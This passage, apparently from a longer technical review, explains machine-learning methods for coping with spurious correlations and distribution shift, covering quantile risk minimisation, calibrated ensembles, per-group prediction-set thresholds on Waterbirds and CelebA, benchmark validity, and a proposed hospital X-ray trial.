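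The loss of accuracy on majority groups can be small. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) describes a method that flags suspected minority images and samples them more often. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, while the majority groups lost one or two points, but this result comes from one training run on one dataset.

### When a spurious feature is worth using

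Suppose half the photographs in a set show the bird clearly, and a classifier can identify it in 99% of them. In the other half, reeds hide most of the bird, and the classifier can identify it from what remains visible only 80% of the time. A classifier that uses only the bird is right on 89.5% of all the images. If it relied on the background whenever reeds hid the bird, it would be right on 97% if 95% of those backgrounds matched, but on only 74.5% if half of them did. Using the background this way improves accuracy as long as more than 80% of those backgrounds match.

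*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) lists noisy core features like these as one known reason why removing a spurious feature lowers accuracy. Another is that removing the feature from a network's internal representation can also damage the core features. The paper adds a third reason, which applies even when the core features are perfect. A model with more parameters than examples tends towards the solution with the smallest parameters, and removing a feature changes that solution, which can help some groups and hurt others.

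Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested a related idea on 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. They trained some models on all the available features and others only on features that very probably cause the outcome. The models with all the features were more accurate in every task, both on data like the training data and in a new domain, such as a different population. High blood pressure, for example, helps to predict who has diabetes, although it is a consequence of the disease and not a cause. It would therefore count as spurious under a strictly causal definition but not under the test of generalisation.

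In reply, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, examined three of the datasets with the largest differences. Many of the non-causal features there had almost the same relation to the outcome in both domains, while several supposedly causal ones did not. They also simulated an outcome

$$y=ax+s\,b\cdot r+\text{noise},$$

where $x$ is the cause, $r$ contains the other features, and $s$ is 1 in training. The model with all the features did better when $s$ was still 1 in the new domain, and the causal model did better when $s$ was −1.

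The causal model has a lower error than the full model only if the relation loses more than half its strength. To see this, let $V$ be the variance of $b\cdot r$, and suppose that $x$ and $r$ are uncorrelated. Beyond the unavoidable noise, the full model has an average squared error of $(1-s)^2V$, because it was trained with $s=1$. The causal model has an error of $s^2V$, because it leaves out the second term. The full model's error is therefore smaller whenever $s$ is above one half.

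Shifts that large may be more common than benchmark results suggest. Ordinary training often has the highest accuracy on new domains in popular benchmarks, but *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is because those benchmarks contain no harmful shift in a spurious correlation. A high average can also hide such a shift. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched the test data of widely used benchmarks and found coherent subsets where better accuracy on familiar data did not go with better accuracy on new data.

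### Softening the worst case

If the worst case is too unlikely to plan for and the average hides too much, a developer can aim for something in between. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, treat domains such as hospitals or camera locations as random draws from a distribution $Q$. They look for a model $f$ that does well in most of them:

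$$\min_{f,\,t}\ t\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_{e\sim Q}\{R_e(f)\le t\}\ge\alpha.$$

$R_e(f)$ is the model's risk, or expected loss, in domain $e$. Setting $\alpha=1$ gives the worst case and $\alpha=0.5$ the median. Suppose one model has a risk of 0.3 in nine out of ten domains and 2.0 in the tenth, while another has a risk of 0.8 in all ten. The second model is better in the worst case, but the first is better at $\alpha=0.9$. In practice, the method fits a smooth curve to the risks in the training domains. The curve extends past the highest of these risks, which allows for new domains where the risk is somewhat higher.

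Eastwood and colleagues tested this on iWildCam, where the task is to identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras. They trained on photographs from 243 cameras and tested on photographs from 48 others.

| Training objective | Mean risk | 90% quantile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average training | 1.31 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| Quantile, $\alpha=0.9$ | 0.98 | 1.81 | 4.48 |

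Group DRO did worse than training to minimise average risk, even on the worst new camera, perhaps because the worst training camera is a poor guide to the worst new one. The quantile method's low mean risk is surprising because the method does not minimise the mean. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the test cameras may not be typical of the distribution. The quantile objective also puts no limit on risk in the remaining tenth of domains, which is hard to defend if those domains are hospitals.

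A developer can also combine an ordinary model with a robust one. Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, rescale each model's outputs so that its average confidence equals its accuracy on held-out data like the training set, then average the two models' probabilities. Across 11 datasets with natural shifts, the combination was right on 90.3% of data like the training set and 74.5% of shifted data, compared with 88.7% and 65.2% for the ordinary model and 86.8% and 72.3% for the robust one.

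The combination does best when the spurious feature disappears in the new data. Suppose the robust model assigns an 80% probability to the correct label, waterbird. If the background is uninformative and the ordinary model assigns 50%, the average is 65% and the prediction is still correct. If the background is misleading and the ordinary model assigns 5%, the average is 42.5% and the prediction is wrong. Consistent with this, Kumar and colleagues found that the combination's accuracy was between those of the two models on three artificial shifts that reversed the correlation.

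Chen and colleagues choose between models instead of averaging them. They calibrate each model, sort the new images into clusters of about 50 similar ones, and use the model with the highest average confidence on each cluster to label its images. This requires a batch of new images but no labels for them. On Waterbirds, the selected model's accuracy on a group was on average 0.7 points below that of the best available model for that group, compared with 2.5 points below for Just Train Twice alone and 5.9 for average training. On MultiNLI, clustering did not help because the clusters did not correspond to the groups.

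Relying on the ordinary model's confidence is risky if a misleading background increases it. Chen and colleagues also warn against using the method when the spurious feature is a protected attribute such as race, because the method would by design let that attribute affect some decisions.

### Reliable prediction sets for the worst group

Accuracy may also be the wrong target. A doctor, for example, may need to know which diagnoses are still possible, not only which is most likely. A prediction set is a list of labels built to include the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Its coverage is how often it does so. With two types of bird, a set can contain one label, both or neither.

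The usual procedure gives every label a score, with higher scores for less probable labels. On held-out labelled images, the developer finds the threshold that 90% of the correct labels' scores fall at or below. The prediction set for a new image contains every label whose score is at or below that threshold. This guarantees that the sets contain the correct label for 90% of images overall, but it doesn't guarantee that rate for any particular group.

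Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, tested whether robust training makes these sets reliable for the worst group. They froze four pretrained networks and fitted the last layer in five ways, including average training, deep feature reweighting, subsampling and group DRO. They resampled the held-out images so that 95% followed the chosen correlation.

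An ordinary model using features from CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, covered 89% of all Waterbirds images but only 51% of waterbirds on land when all groups shared one threshold. Giving each group its own threshold raised coverage of waterbirds on land to 85% without changing the model. Deep feature reweighting with a shared threshold also reached 85%.

The table shows worst-group coverage with average training, and the range in points between the training methods with the highest and lowest coverage.

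| Dataset and network | Shared threshold | Per-group thresholds | Range, shared | Range, per-group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 56.4% | 87.0% | 29.0 | 0.8 |
| Waterbirds, CLIP | 50.9% | 85.4% | 35.8 | 2.4 |
| Waterbirds, DINOv2 | 81.8% | 88.1% | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 | 64.7% | 86.5% | 21.7 | 0.7 |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 82.1% | 88.0% | 7.1 | 0.3 |
| CelebA, CLIP | 82.2% | 88.6% | 5.9 | 0.3 |
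| CelebA, DINOv2 | 81.3% | 88.5% | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| CelebA, ViT-B/16 | 80.4% | 88.6% | 0.3 | 0.9 |

(The ranges in the last two rows leave out average training, because its worst-group accuracy was below a minimum that the researchers had set.)

The choice of training method therefore moved worst-group coverage by up to 0.358 with a shared threshold, but by at most 0.024 with per-group thresholds. To see why, let $\pi$ be the worst group's share of the held-out images, and let $F_w$ and $F_r$ be the coverage of that group and of the rest. A shared threshold makes $\pi F_w+(1-\pi)F_r=0.9$, which rearranges to

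$$0.9-F_w=(1-\pi)(F_r-F_w).$$

Waterbirds on land make up 2.5% of the held-out images, so sets that cover only 51% of them can still reach 90% coverage overall by covering 91% of the other images. The other groups therefore almost entirely determine the threshold, which is too strict for waterbirds on land because their correct labels tend to have higher scores. Robust training helps by making the groups' scores more alike.

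Per-group thresholds make each group's coverage about 90% for any model, including one that guesses. (The figures in the table are a little lower, mainly because each is the lowest of four noisy estimates.) Octadion and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the result holds by construction. The experiment does show how badly a shared threshold can fail and how much that failure depends on training.

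A model that guesses can reach 90% coverage by often listing both labels, so coverage cannot replace accuracy as a target. In the CLIP example, per-group thresholds raised the average size of the prediction sets for waterbirds on land from 1.08 labels to 1.28, so at least 28% of those sets contained both possible labels. The best robust method reduced the average to 1.16. Robust methods gave the worst group smaller sets than average training did in five of the six comparisons, though the evidence is too weak to rank the methods. Larger sets can also do harm. Octadion and colleagues cite an experiment by Cresswell and colleagues in which people made decisions using prediction sets. Equalising coverage led to the largest differences in outcomes between groups, because it made the sets more unequal in size.

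Per-group thresholds also require more information than group DRO, which needs no group labels after training. The developer must know the background of every held-out and new image to compare each candidate label with the right group's threshold. Predicting the background from the network's features worked nearly as well, with coverage within two points in 30 of 34 cases, but this still requires background labels for the training set. When the feature is gender, it also means guessing a sensitive attribute for each person. Octadion and colleagues advise against this unless the developer already holds that attribute lawfully or uses the guesses only for an internal audit.

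The study covers two datasets with two labels each, and most of its networks were frozen. When the researchers fine-tuned all of ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with three objectives, the range was 24.9 points with a shared threshold and 0.4 with per-group thresholds, so freezing does not seem to explain the result. But their ResNet-50 models were weak. Average training reached a worst-group accuracy of 51.0% on Waterbirds, compared with a published 72.6%. A better model would probably have lost less coverage under a shared threshold. Resampling made blond men 47.5% of the held-out CelebA images, so only the Waterbirds results show what happens to a rare group.

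### Evidence from systems in use

Success on one benchmark does not reliably predict success even on other benchmarks. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared published results for 22 methods and found that the best one on Waterbirds, deep feature reweighting, was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. They also measured how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation by comparing how well a reweighted model and an ordinary one predict the worst group's labels. The correlation mattered a great deal on CelebA and Waterbirds, but not on MultiNLI. The MultiNLI result weakens the best evidence for preferring group DRO to balancing.

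The choice of method also mattered little on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from around the world. Bell and colleagues tried three ways of using benchmark results to choose a method for that dataset, and accuracy on the worst region ranged only from 58.65% to 59.25%. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) similarly notes that methods that excel on synthetic tasks still leave large gaps on the natural shifts in *WILDS*.

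Hospitals could find out whether the gains carry over by running an ordinary and a robust model on the same incoming X-rays, without letting either affect treatment. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the models are equally accurate wherever they agree, so experts would only need to check the cases where they differ. Checking a random 400 of these would show, to within about five percentage points, how often each model is right when they differ. If the models differed on 8% of X-rays and the robust one was right in 60% of those cases, its overall accuracy would be 1.6 points higher than the ordinary model's.

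The hospitals should include some that supplied no training data, and the trial should last long enough for equipment and patients to change. Experts would also need to check a random sample of all the X-rays to measure how often the spurious feature conflicts with the diagnosis, and to measure the coverage and size of each group's prediction sets. The conflict rate would make it possible to test whether the Waterbirds figures carry over. If they do, a hospital where 40% of cases conflict would gain about two points of accuracy from the robust model. A much smaller gain would suggest that the errors come mainly from something other than the known spurious feature, such as new equipment that changes the images within every group. Recording what each error would have meant for the patient would let the hospital decide whether lower average accuracy is worth accepting.
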